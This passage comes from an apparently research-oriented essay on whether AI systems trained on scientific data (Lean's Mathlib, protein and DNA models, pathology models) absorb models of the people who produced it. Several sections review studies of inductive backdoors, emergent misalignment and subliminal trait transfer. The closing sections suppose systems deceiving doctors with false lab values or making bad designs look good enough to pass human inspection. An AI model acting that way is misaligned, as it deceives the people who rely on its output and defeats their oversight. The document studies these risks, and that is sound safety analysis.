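| Script | It must produce a valid term | Tactics and intermediate claims | Only its effects on the term |
| Term | Every step must be valid | The route | The route |

With arbitrary labels in place of all the names, the term becomes:

```
fun a b c p q => (fun r => T1 r) (T2 p q)
```

This still shows that the author proved an intermediate claim separately, although the kernel would also have accepted T1 (T2 p q). T1 and T2 still refer to particular earlier theorems, so a learner can see which results the author relied on.

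The theorem's statement also survives, and it is weaker than x ≤ z, which the proof establishes halfway through. Someone building a library would normally keep the stronger fact, so a learner might suspect that the theorem had another purpose, and it is in fact a teaching example.

The author could also have written the conclusion as z + 1 ≥ x, which means the same thing. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis, 2020) describes a linter, a program that checks for bad style, that flags > and ≥ in Mathlib's theorems. The rule exists because some of Lean's automation doesn't treat the two forms as equivalent. A learner with only stripped terms would detect that one form is rare, but it would need information about the automation to work out why.

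### Names, files and logical dependence

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, looked for human organisation across the whole library. They used a snapshot from February 2026 with 308,129 declarations, mostly theorems and definitions. They drew an edge from each declaration to every other declaration that appears in its compiled term. In the example above, the theorem would have edges to Nat.le_trans and Nat.le_succ_of_le. The full network has 8.4 million edges.

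Li and colleagues calculate that Lean inserted 74.2 percent of all these edges without a person typing them. When someone proves that a + 0 = a by citing one earlier result, for example, Lean adds references to its own definitions of the plus sign and of numerals. The most cited declaration in the library, with 89,936 citations, is the one that interprets numerals.

They then compared three ways of grouping the declarations. The first is by namespace, the prefix of a name, such as "Nat" in Nat.le_trans, and the second is by file. The third is by an algorithm that uses only the edges to find communities, which are groups with many connections inside them and few to the outside. It found 22, and the seven largest correspond roughly to fields such as algebra, category theory and analysis.

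To measure how well two groupings A and B agree, they used normalised mutual information (NMI):

NMI(A, B) = 2 × I(A;B) ÷ (H(A) + H(B))

H(A) is the uncertainty about which of A's groups a randomly chosen declaration belongs to, and I(A;B) is the mutual information between the two groupings. The score is 1 if the groupings are identical and 0 if knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. Namespaces and files score 0.71, while namespaces and communities score 0.34. As a rough comparison, two groupings with two equal groups each would score 0.71 if they agreed on 95 percent of declarations and 0.34 if they agreed on 83 percent.

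Li and colleagues conclude that people's naming and filing agree with each other much better than either agrees with logic. This is believable, since the same contributor often picks both the name and the file. But the two scores are hard to compare, because the first involves 2,241 namespaces and 6,993 files, whereas the second involves only 22 communities. NMI isn't corrected for chance and tends to be higher when groups are small, so even a random assignment of declarations to thousands of files would score above zero. Li and colleagues also report a chance-corrected score of 0.18 for namespaces and communities, but they don't report one for namespaces and files.

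Lean inserted three-quarters of the network's edges, so calling the network "logic" is an overstatement. Some of the mismatch is between people's categories and the way Lean works internally, because a theorem in any field that mentions a number gets an edge to the same declaration about numerals.

The same caution applies to the finding that 50.9 percent of edges cross from one namespace to another. Another 29.9 percent lacked the information needed to classify them, so about 73 percent of the classifiable edges cross. Even among 32 broad folders such as Algebra and Topology, about half the edges cross folders.

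In 584 files, no declaration depends on any other in the same file. Most of these files collect lemmas about one topic so that people can find them, which reveals a working habit, or grade 3. A learner could detect this habit only if its data included which declarations share a file or a name prefix, and not from the dependency edges alone.

Li and colleagues attribute the typical file size to how much a developer can hold in working memory. If they are right, file size reflects a general fact about human minds, but they didn't measure anyone's memory, and they note elsewhere that people split files to keep compilation times down.

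The choice between "theorem" and "lemma" is a better-supported trace. Lean treats them identically, but mathematicians usually reserve "theorem" for more important results. Compilation removes the distinction, but Li and colleagues matched 175,567 results to their source code and found that those marked "theorem" had 5.16 citations on average, against 3.52 for those marked "lemma". The choice of word therefore reflects a judgement of importance, though imprecisely, since one result marked "lemma" has 15,574 citations and over a third of those marked "theorem" have none.

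### Which theorems get in

There are infinitely many provable statements, so people have to choose which ones are worth formalising. The mathlib Community (2020), in *The Lean Mathematical Library*, explains that many contributors had a background in pure mathematics, which shaped what they added. In December 2019 the library had 17,382 lines on topology but 1,394 on number theory and 848 on geometry. One contributor had switched to Lean from another proof assistant to formalise the Gromov–Hausdorff space, a space whose points are compact spaces. Its presence in such a young library reflects one person's interests, and would still do so if names and comments were deleted.

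People also choose definitions. The mathlib Community gives three ways to define a group, which differ in whether the set and the operation are part of the definition or supplied separately. They are essentially the same mathematically, but the choice affects how well Lean's automated search works. Asher and Pellegrino (2026) point out in *Lean Census* that Mathlib builds the real numbers from Cauchy sequences, sequences whose terms get ever closer together. Outside a few files, the library uses only general properties of the real numbers, so contributors could replace the construction with another. A learner that saw only stripped terms could identify the construction, but could not tell whether people chose it for elegance, convenience or familiarity.

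The communities that match the traditional fields are harder to interpret. Perhaps mathematics really does divide that way, so that any intelligent being would end up with something like algebra and something like analysis. Or perhaps the contributors formalised what they learned at university, in the way they learned it. Li and colleagues raise this question and leave it open. The network alone is not enough evidence to settle it, because all of it comes from one set of producers.

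### Proofs written by machines

AI systems now write Lean libraries with millions of lines of code, so researchers can compare human proofs with AI-written ones. Aryal compiled 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and compared their roughly 36,000 theorems with those in Mathlib.

He first compared the text, using a simple language model trained on Mathlib's source code. The model needed 5.15 bits per token (a word, part of a name or a symbol) to predict Mathlib code that it hadn't seen, and 7.00 bits to predict OpenAI's code. Names accounted for 76 percent of the gap, so removing them would remove most of the difference between the two styles in this test.

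Aryal then turned to the proof terms, where he erased the names of hypotheses, reduced each statement to its outermost symbol, and recorded how often each hypothesis was used. He compared how common each kind of step was in OpenAI's projects and in Mathlib. By this measure, the projects were 280 bits from Mathlib. Even random samples of Mathlib were 49 bits from the rest of it, so the absolute number means little, and the useful figure is the ratio of the two distances, 5.8.

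For a second human comparison, he used two research projects, which formalise Carleson's theorem and sphere eversion. The people who wrote them, like OpenAI's systems, were trying to prove particular results rather than build a reference library.

| | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from Mathlib, relative to random samples of Mathlib | 1 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| The same, with automation reduced to single steps | 1 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
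| Proofs with an intermediate claim | 17% | 33% | 47% |
| Proofs that would be shorter without their intermediate claims | 13% | 26% | 40% |

The second row accounts for automatic tactics. When a proof calls one, the tactic writes a long certificate into the term, so the term partly records which tools the author used. Certificates made up 32 percent of the steps in OpenAI's proofs and 9 percent in Mathlib's. After Aryal reduced each certificate to a single step, the human research projects looked like Mathlib, but OpenAI's proofs still did not.

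People also made better use of repetition. An author can shorten a proof by proving a repeated argument once and reusing it. In proofs without automation, Mathlib achieved 86 percent of the shortening this makes possible, the human research projects 82 percent and OpenAI's 55 percent.

These results suggest that a proof term can reveal what kind of producer wrote it, even without the text. It's unclear how much of the difference comes from the producer, because the human research sample had only 11 compiled projects from two efforts and the comparison of steps didn't control for subject. With automation and routine rewriting removed, the largest difference involved chains of inequalities, and Aryal acknowledges that this may reflect the subjects of OpenAI's projects.

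Asher and Pellegrino compared Mathlib with two other human-written libraries and four AI-written ones, and found differences in the same direction:

| | Three human-written libraries | Four AI-written libraries | One-off proofs by Mathlib's community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate claims per theorem | 0.21–0.64 | 0.81–3.22 | 0.89 |
| Declarations marked private | 1–4% | 14–37% | 3.3% |
| Theorems with three or more explicit arguments | 23–31% | 44–54% | 19% |

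"Private" means other files can't use the declaration, and an explicit argument is one the user has to supply instead of leaving Lean to infer it.

The last column is the most informative. Mathlib's community keeps a separate archive of proofs that it doesn't intend as building blocks, and these contain about as many intermediate claims as the AI-written libraries. So this difference may depend more on a proof's purpose than on who wrote it. The archive resembles Mathlib on the other two measures, so purpose doesn't explain those differences. But both measures concern markings for Lean's front end, which the kernel ignores and which would disappear from a stripped term. Asher and Pellegrino say they are not estimating an effect of authorship. They also tried several dozen statistics and reported the ones they found most illustrative, which makes the contrast look sharper than a random selection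 would.

Asher and Pellegrino call any library "human-written" if people review every contribution, even if AI tools drafted some of it. Mathlib's reviewers shorten and rewrite proofs before accepting them, so much of its style comes from the community rather than the person named at the top of the file.

Machine-written proofs also carry human traces. *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026) turns Lean proofs from a system called AxiomProver into an ordinary paper. It notes that Lean code tends to follow whichever lemmas and tactics are most convenient in the library, rather than the clearest line of thought. People decided which lemmas to include in Mathlib, so developers who replaced human proofs with AI-written ones would still be training their system on those decisions.

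### Identifying the author

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model can identify the individual author of a formal proof. The closest evidence comes from ordinary computer code. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) reports that language models, given one earlier sample from each author, could identify who wrote a program with up to 65 percent accuracy in C++ and 68.7 percent in Java. AI-written programs can be recognisable too. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports up to 97.56 percent accuracy in telling apart two related models from their C code, and up to 95.40 percent with more than two candidates.

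These figures may be far too high for proofs, because source code contains variable names, layout and often comments, none of which survive in a stripped proof term. Mathlib's review process would probably lower the figures further.

Mathlib's files list their authors, so the data already exist for testing whether a model can identify who wrote a proof. But contributors specialise, like the chemists whose molecules a classifier could recognise, so a model might identify someone only because that person wrote most of the library's results on one subject. For a fairer test, researchers could ask several people to prove the same theorems, strip the terms and see whether a model could match each proof to its author.

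### The library with and without its English

Stripped proof terms clearly reach grade 2, since they can help distinguish one group of producers from another. They also reach the lower part of grade 3, because they show what contributors thought worth proving and how they divided up their arguments. They contain little about the reasons for those choices, and nothing in them has been shown to help anyone influence people.

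Mathlib as people download it also includes author lines, which show who wrote a file without the need for a classifier. Contributors must explain every definition in a short English comment, and van Doorn and colleagues describe a linter that enforces this. A model that learns to predict these comments learns something about what mathematicians need explained. The definition of data about nature used here excludes the comments because they are prose about the findings, but a developer who downloaded "a library of formal proofs" would get them anyway.

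The linters themselves contain information about the mistakes people make. One checks for names such as list.list.reverse, which appear when someone pastes a full name into a section that adds the prefix automatically. Another flags assumptions that a theorem never uses, which van Doorn and colleagues call a very common beginner's mistake. They also tried to make the warnings clear to novices. The linters are part of Mathlib, so a system trained on the whole library would see a list of typical human errors along with advice written for the people who make them. This is solidly grade 3 and closer to grade 4 than anything in the proofs, although the errors concern only how people write Lean.

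A short program could delete the comments, author lines and linters and replace every name with a number, but it couldn't remove the human choice of theorems. To remove that, developers would need a computer to pick provable statements at random, much like the random reactions in the amine experiment. Most of those statements would be useless for the mathematics anyone wants the system to do.

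## Studies of AI systems trained on scientific or narrow technical data

A system may not learn the human traces in its training data. Training favors patterns that lower the system's error, so a human habit that a purpose-built classifier finds in ChEMBL might not affect a model that predicts something else. Researchers have to examine trained systems to find out.

A system's starting point matters a great deal. Some systems start from random weights and train only on scientific data, as a STEM AI would. Others start as language models, which have already learned from a huge amount of human text, and are then briefly trained further, or fine-tuned, on a narrow dataset. If a fine-tuned language model has a model of humans, the obvious explanation is the human text it learned from before fine-tuning.

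### AlphaFold and protein language models

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor, was trained on thousands of structures in the Protein Data Bank, according to Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*. It takes a protein's amino acid sequence and outputs the positions of the protein's atoms, so it cannot take or answer questions about people.

The training data of a system that predicts protein shapes from sequences certainly holds traces of the people who produced it. Biologists chose which proteins to study, with a strong preference for human ones, and how to crystallise them, often with polyethylene glycol. Knowing the additive is of little use for predicting a shape from a sequence. The choice of proteins is harder to avoid learning from, because it determines which shapes appear most often in the training data.

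Protein language models learn to predict amino acids in a sequence, much as ordinary language models predict words. *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* reports that they give systematically higher probabilities to proteins from certain species, regardless of the protein, largely because the databases contain more sequences from those species. People who design proteins often treat a high probability as a sign that a protein will work well. Biologists' preference for some species can therefore look like a fact about which proteins work well, much as the Galaxy Zoo volunteers' habit looked like a fact about the sky.

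*Beyond Nativeness*, a 2026 study of the ESM family of protein language models, examined viral proteins, which are scarce in the training data. In the models' internal representations, viral proteins lie between well-predicted cellular proteins and randomly shuffled sequences. The gap between viral and cellular proteins narrows as the models grow, but by different amounts for different families of virus.

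By the definition used here, a protein language model contains a very small human model, because it predicts which species biologists tend to sequence. But it cannot distinguish a species that people like to study from one that simply has many proteins, so it is grade 1 at best. A test of AlphaFold for anything further would have to examine the network's internal states instead of its output, for example by checking whether they can be used to identify which laboratory solved a structure.

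### Evo 2

Evo 2 is a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, and its partners. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they trained the larger of its two versions, which has 40 billion weights, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The letters came from more than 128,000 whole genomes, including human ones, and from mixed samples, according to the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*.

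The model outputs either DNA or the probability of a given DNA sequence. Brixi and colleagues could tell from these probabilities that it had learned a good deal of biology without any labels for genes. When they changed a letter in a start codon, the three letters where the code for a protein begins, the probability dropped sharply. Within the gene, changes to the third letter of each codon lowered it less than changes to the other two, as expected, since the third letter often makes no difference to the protein.

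One human decision is easy to detect in the trained model Evo 2. Brixi and colleagues left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Evo 2 predicts such genomes poorly, and its probabilities don't correlate with how well the proteins of human viruses work. Someone who has the viral sequences can therefore see what the developers withheld. Evo 2 can't make that comparison, because the removed genomes are as absent from its data as genomes that never existed. A very strong reasoner might still suspect that something was removed, since animal genomes contain the remains of old viruses.

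Brixi and colleagues describe Evo 2 as learning from DNA sequence alone, but according to the description of its dataset, *OpenGenome2*, the sequences prepared for training include phylogenetic tags, which mark an organism's place in the tree of life. These tags reflect both evolution and how biologists currently classify organisms.

Such labels can also show their age. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested models trained on images and text, and found that they often put snakes in the class Reptilia, which the paper's reference taxonomy has replaced with four classes. Accepting such older names raised the models' class-level score by 8 percentage points. The paper treats this difference as a measure of how old the training data is. It could equally reflect how many people still use the old class, but in either case the label reflects a convention of the people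 who wrote it.

Brixi and colleagues also used Evo 2 to produce DNA designs that spell out short messages in Morse code. They chose the messages themselves and used other models to select the generated sequences whose accessible regions had the right lengths, so the designs don't show that Evo 2 has knowledge of people.

The main tests of Evo 2 concern biology. One could look for knowledge of people by taking several genomes of the same species from different sequencing centres and checking whether Evo 2's internal states identify the centre. This would test for grade 2. No one can ask Evo 2, in any ordinary sense, how people respond to flattery, because it processes and generates only DNA sequences.

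The Arc Institute's review of Evo 2's first year describes work by Breslow and colleagues on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the input without any change to the weights. Evo 2 has this ability, which researchers had assumed was related to human language, and does better at it than Qwen3 language models of similar size. This result should make developers of a science-only system more careful. A more general science-only system with the same ability could begin to predict people after training if records of what they do appeared in its input, even if people had been kept out of its training data.

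### Pathology models that recognise the medical centre

The clearest test of whether a trained system carries traces of the people who produced its data comes from pathology. Laboratories stain thin slices of tissue and scan them, and the colours vary with the staining fluid, the procedure and the scanner. Pathology foundation models learn from large collections of these scans and turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use, for instance, to recognise a cancer. The images show human tissue, but like genomes they count as data about nature.

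To find out how much the models keep of a laboratory's signature, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 small images that covered five cancers and five medical centres. They ran the images through ten models and trained simple classifiers to predict the cancer or the centre from the embedding alone. These are the results for four of the models:

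| Model | Accuracy for cancer type | Accuracy for medical centre |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| Phikon-v2 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| UNI | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| UNI2-h | 75.4% | 96.0% |

Always guessing the most common centre would be right only about a quarter of the time. Each slide supplied ten images, so splitting a slide's images between the training and test sets could have inflated the scores, but it would have inflated the cancer and centre scores equally. The gap between them probably exists because some images show too little to identify the cancer, while every image shows the stain.

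A high score proves only that the embedding contains the information, which was in the image to begin with. It is more revealing to look at which images a model places close together. For each image, de Jong and colleagues found the 50 images with the most similar embeddings, and calculated

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer ÷ neighbours with the same centre

with both counts added up over all the images. Nine of the ten models scored below 1, so their embeddings grouped images by centre more than by cancer. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. The exception was Virchow2, at 1.2.

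The centre also affected the models' mistakes. De Jong and colleagues took images that a nearest-neighbour classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer and checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 percent of the closest ones did.

More recent work has reduced the problem without solving it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that none of the 20 models compared was fully robust, although those with more training data tended to do better. Standardising the colours and then correcting the embeddings did not remove the effect either. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes a further attempt to reduce the problem in ten models, tested on images from 34 centres.

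This is good evidence that ordinary training can preserve a trace nobody asked for and make it a main feature of how a system organises what it has learned. But the trace is clearly at grade 2. Even if the embedding identifies the laboratory almost perfectly, it has mostly picked up dye and scanner settings, and it would be hard to infer anything the technicians believe from those.

### Old bird names and the nineteenth century

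Language models can infer much more from much less data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a seemingly harmless list of species. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset. Each example pairs a request for a bird's name with one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* that have since gone out of use, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk".

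After this training, GPT-4.1 behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even in answers that had nothing to do with birds. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example that it put the number of US states at 38, a figure that was correct from 1876 to 1889 but would not appear in a list of birds.

Betley and colleagues found the effect much weaker in models whose weights are public. Clarke and colleagues trained two small models of this kind, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, on 600 examples with old names. They asked the models ten general questions and had another language model judge the answers. At most 10 percent of the answers sounded like the nineteenth century. When they trained on 5,000 examples, made by rewording the requests, at most 4.9 percent did.

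Other datasets affect a wider range of models. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, collected many small datasets that gave one language model a nineteenth-century manner, then fine-tuned five other models on them. About 85 percent of the datasets had the effect in all five. Ye and colleagues counted any significant increase over a model's usual rate, so the effects could be small. They take this result as a sign that side effects depend mostly on the data rather than on the particular model. That inference is reasonable within limits, but all six models had learned from human text, so the comparison can't show what the same data would do to a model that had not.

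### Calling up a human model and building one

Marks and colleagues explain the bird-name result by what happens before fine-tuning. A language model first learns to predict books, news articles, code and forum discussions, and to do this well it has to model the people in them. In one of their examples, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and to continue the story sensibly, a model needs some representation of what each of them wants and believes. By the end of this stage, the model can imitate a wide range of characters. On this account, fine-tuning on a question and an answer makes the model's usual character more like somebody who would give that answer.

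Some invented numbers show why a small cue is enough. Suppose a model can imitate a million characters, all equally likely at first, and one of them is a nineteenth-century naturalist. Picking out one in a million takes about 20 bits. If the naturalist is ten times as likely as the average character to use a certain old bird name, that name supplies

log2(10) ≈ 3.3 bits

After six such names, the naturalist is about as likely as all the other characters combined. Real fine-tuning follows this pattern less neatly, and the small models in Clarke and colleagues' experiment mostly kept answering as before, perhaps because they had learned the narrower rule of using old names when asked about birds.

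Those 20 bits only select a description of the nineteenth century that the model already had, including the number of states, what doctors believed and how people wrote letters. A system trained from scratch on bird records would have no such description. It could learn that "Swallow-tailed Hawk" goes with early dates, if the records had dates, and it might learn to tell two naturalists apart by the bird names they used. But it could not learn from any number of these records that the United States had 38 states.

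Calling up a model of humans is therefore very different from building one, and the bird names are evidence only of the first. Experiments with insecure code also give this distinction some direct support. When developers fine-tune a language model to write code with security holes, it often starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts a control in which the same code appears as material for a security course, and the effect largely disappears. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and it seems to matter what sort of person would write it and why.

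The same paper identified a small set of directions that existed in a model's internal states before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. That model had never trained on the bad code, so this result is hard to explain if the code built the harmful character from nothing.

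Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to find the source of the character. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened internal features connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation. They searched a million web documents for text associated with the features that mattered and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. The search makes human stories a plausible source of the character, but it doesn't show that a model needs these particular stories to learn it.

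Fine-tuning a general language model on chemistry to make a STEM AI would leave its model of humans in place, and the chemistry data could activate parts of that model that nobody expected. People are also not very good at predicting such effects. Ye and colleagues showed machine learning researchers sets of training examples and asked which of eight behaviours each set would cause. The researchers chose a behaviour that occurred in 63 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

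### Traits that pass through numbers

The most surprising evidence that plain data can carry hidden traits is an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). If a person's fondness for cats could pass through a list of numbers, a table of measurements would look a good deal less safe. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

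1. Researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. They have the teacher continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that a student model fine-tuned only on numbers generated by a teacher model that prefers cats often names cats more than it did before. This happened mainly when the teacher and student were copies of the same starting model.

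A short calculation shows why copies are special. Let d be the change in weights that makes the teacher love cats. This also shifts its answers to number prompts slightly, by about Jd, where J is the matrix that relates small changes in the weights to changes in those answers. Suppose the student starts from the teacher's original weights and takes one small step to reduce its squared error against the teacher's answers. The step is proportional to JᵀJd, and its overlap with the teacher's own change is proportional to

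dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

So when the student is trained to imitate the numbers, its step can't point away from the weight change that made the teacher prefer cats, and it points partly towards that change whenever the numbers have shifted. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix, so the calculation no longer connects the numbers with cats.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the shared start matters. They used small language models from the Pythia family, some of which differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their training data. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers:

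| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal. Without a shared starting point, the typical gain almost vanishes, but one run still gained 61 points, so a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between models from two different families, OLMo and Qwen.

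The effect is also fragile between copies. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's weights instead of training a small add-on, and that it usually faded when the test prompt opened differently from the training prompts. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while adjusting all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the first limit doesn't always hold.

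Researchers also disagree about what in the numbers carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as practically a random network, partly because shuffling the numbers had destroyed the signal in earlier work. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models.

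Subliminal learning is weak evidence about what networks can learn from human producers, such as whether a chemist's rounding habits could reveal her personality. The student model inherits the teacher's preference for cats because numbers and cats happen to be connected in the same way in both models' weights, not because it infers from the numbers that somebody likes cats. A chemist shares no weights with any network. Even between two Pythia models with different starting weights and data order, the median gain was under one point, though they share a design and training text and so are far more alike than either is to a chemist.

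Subliminal learning also gives traits little opportunity to pass from language models into a STEM AI. If developers train a new system from random weights on measurements or proofs that a language model produced, the two won't share a starting point. The main exception is data with more ordinary meaning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the questions behind the data cover a broad range of topics. Tang and colleagues point out that such text can carry much richer content than numbers, so this transfer may have more in common with the traces any reader could pick up, such as the intermediate claims in machine-written proofs.

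### Systems that already have the text

The leading general-purpose systems of 2026, which people also use for mathematics and science, are language models that start from human text. Leakage from scientific data adds very little to what such a system can learn about people. A model that can continue the story of Linda and David must already represent ambition, deceit and a lukewarm reference, which involve far more knowledge of people than the popularity of 70 amines does. Scientific data can add mostly specialised information, such as which laboratory tends to make which molecules.

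The question is open only for systems, such as Evo 2, that were not trained on text. Any model of humans in these systems would have to come from the data itself, and the best-documented human trace in such a system so far is the signature of a laboratory's stain.

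## Whether the traces are enough for manipulation or deception

The traces that researchers have found show which laboratory made a molecule, which amines chemists favour and when doctors are worried. Supporters of STEM AI fear a system that deceives or manipulates people, which would be worse than one that only has this information.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe deception as giving a false impression of one's identity, intentions or actions to influence someone in pursuit of a goal. Manipulation has no agreed definition, so here it means changing what people believe or do by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement instead of giving them good reasons. A forged certificate can deceive someone with sound judgement, and a flatterer can manipulate without saying anything false.

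A system would need three things for either:

| | Deception | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What people will conclude from what they see | What sways people other than good reasons |
| A channel | Any output that people rely on, even a single number | Usually language or images, often over repeated contact |
| An objective | Training or instructions that reward false beliefs | Training or instructions that reward influence |

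Researchers can study a model's knowledge of how to manipulate people separately from any goal of doing so. In nine experiments with 10,101 participants, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative cues and, separately, how much participants' beliefs or behaviour change. The researchers supplied the goal themselves, giving the model a covert one in both test conditions. Traces in scientific data are relevant mainly to the knowledge of how to manipulate.

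### What the traces leave out

To influence people, a system has to predict how they will respond to something it does. Scientific records mostly show what people chose in the ordinary course of their work, when nobody was trying to sway them. The amine counts help predict what a chemist will order next, but they include no case in which someone tried to talk a chemist into a different amine.

Ana, the invented chemist, nearly always picks pH 8. If she does it out of convenience, a free bottle of pH 6 buffer might change her mind. If she believes pH 8 works best, she would want to see yields. If she is copying her supervisor, it would help to mention that the supervisor has switched. Her records fit all three explanations equally well, so a system with only the records would have to guess which approach to try.

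Some records do show how people respond to things, such as Galaxy Zoo volunteers to pictures or doctors to blood tests. A system that reported laboratory results could learn that certain values tend to precede another test, then report a false value to get a doctor to order that test. Data about nature would have been enough for this deception. But the system would gain only another blood test, and nothing in the hospital data would help it persuade the doctor to connect it to the internet.

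On the four-grade scale, the traces fall well short of grade 4. They support a few narrow rules about professional routine but reveal nothing about whom people trust, what frightens them or how they behave once they suspect a trick. The rules may still matter in one situation, when people check a chemistry system's work, because those people are chemists and the rules describe chemists' routines.

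### When the inspector has the same habits

Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* is about what a human inspection is worth. Suppose a system produces many designs, half of them good, and inspectors approve 90 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad ones. (The numbers are invented.) The chance that an approved design is good is

0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%

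Now suppose that the system has a model of the inspectors and makes its bad designs look better, so that 80 percent of them pass. The chance falls to

0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40) ≈ 53%

which is hardly better than no inspection. The system needn't intend to fool anyone. If it searches for designs that will pass, and a design that merely looks good is easier to produce than one that is good, the search will mostly turn up the former. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers. The higher the student's score, the less it reveals about whether the student knows the subject.

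Working habits are enough to cause a mild version of this problem. A system trained on published recipes might propose a reaction at pH 8 with a popular amine, and a chemist who learned from the same recipes would probably find the proposal sensible. But the random reactions showed no detectable advantage for popular amines, so familiarity is little evidence that the reaction will work. Because the chemist shares the system's bias, the inspection can't catch it.

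The remedy in this case is to run the reaction, since what happens in a sealed vessel doesn't depend on the chemist's habits. A proof assistant is a similarly independent check on a proof. The problem remains for designs that are too expensive or dangerous to test, which people have to judge by inspection.

### How close modelling people is to manipulating them

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument is based on the premise that developers will make mistakes, so the first very capable system will probably differ somewhat from its intended design. They therefore want every system close to that design to be safe too. A system with an accurate model of people is very close to one that manipulates them, because the two differ only in how they use the same knowledge.

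They give the example of an objective whose sign is reversed by mistake. A system meant to satisfy human preferences would then work to frustrate them, while the same mistake in a system meant to solve abstract puzzles would be much less frightening. By the same reasoning, a bug could do little harm with the traces in chemical data, since a chemistry system that reversed what it knew about chemists' habits would recommend amines that chemists seldom choose.

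Two years later, in a conversation with Rohin Shah, Garrabrant gave a different account of this closeness. He was now mainly concerned with whether people who inspect a system's internal workings could tell the two behaviours apart, and less with the system slipping from one into the other. He thought that after twenty years of effort they might distinguish a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but he saw no hope of their distinguishing honest thinking about people from manipulative thinking about people. He concluded that developers should forbid thinking about people altogether, because inspectors would have a better chance of enforcing that rule.

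Traces make the rule harder to state. Garrabrant suggested a rough version, in which inspectors might ask whether the system has any mutual information with what people do. The pathology models would fail this test just because they retain traces of each laboratory's staining. Every system trained on real scientific data would probably fail too, which would make the test useless.

A more practical rule would allow information about how past records were produced and forbid predictions of how a reader will react to the system's output. The pathology models would satisfy this rule. But the same piece of knowledge can serve both purposes. "Chemists usually choose this amine" describes the literature, and it also predicts which proposals a chemist will accept. To enforce the rule, inspectors would have to find out what the system uses that knowledge for, and Garrabrant doubts that they can. So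 grade 3 traces do make his line less clear. The consequences are limited, though, because a system can't do much with this knowledge except make its proposals look familiar.

### Where human information comes from

Shah agreed that modelling people is close to manipulating them, although he was more optimistic about oversight. He thought the task largely determines how much a system models people. A system that sells things has to understand customers, whereas one that does physics can mostly ignore people, however each is trained.

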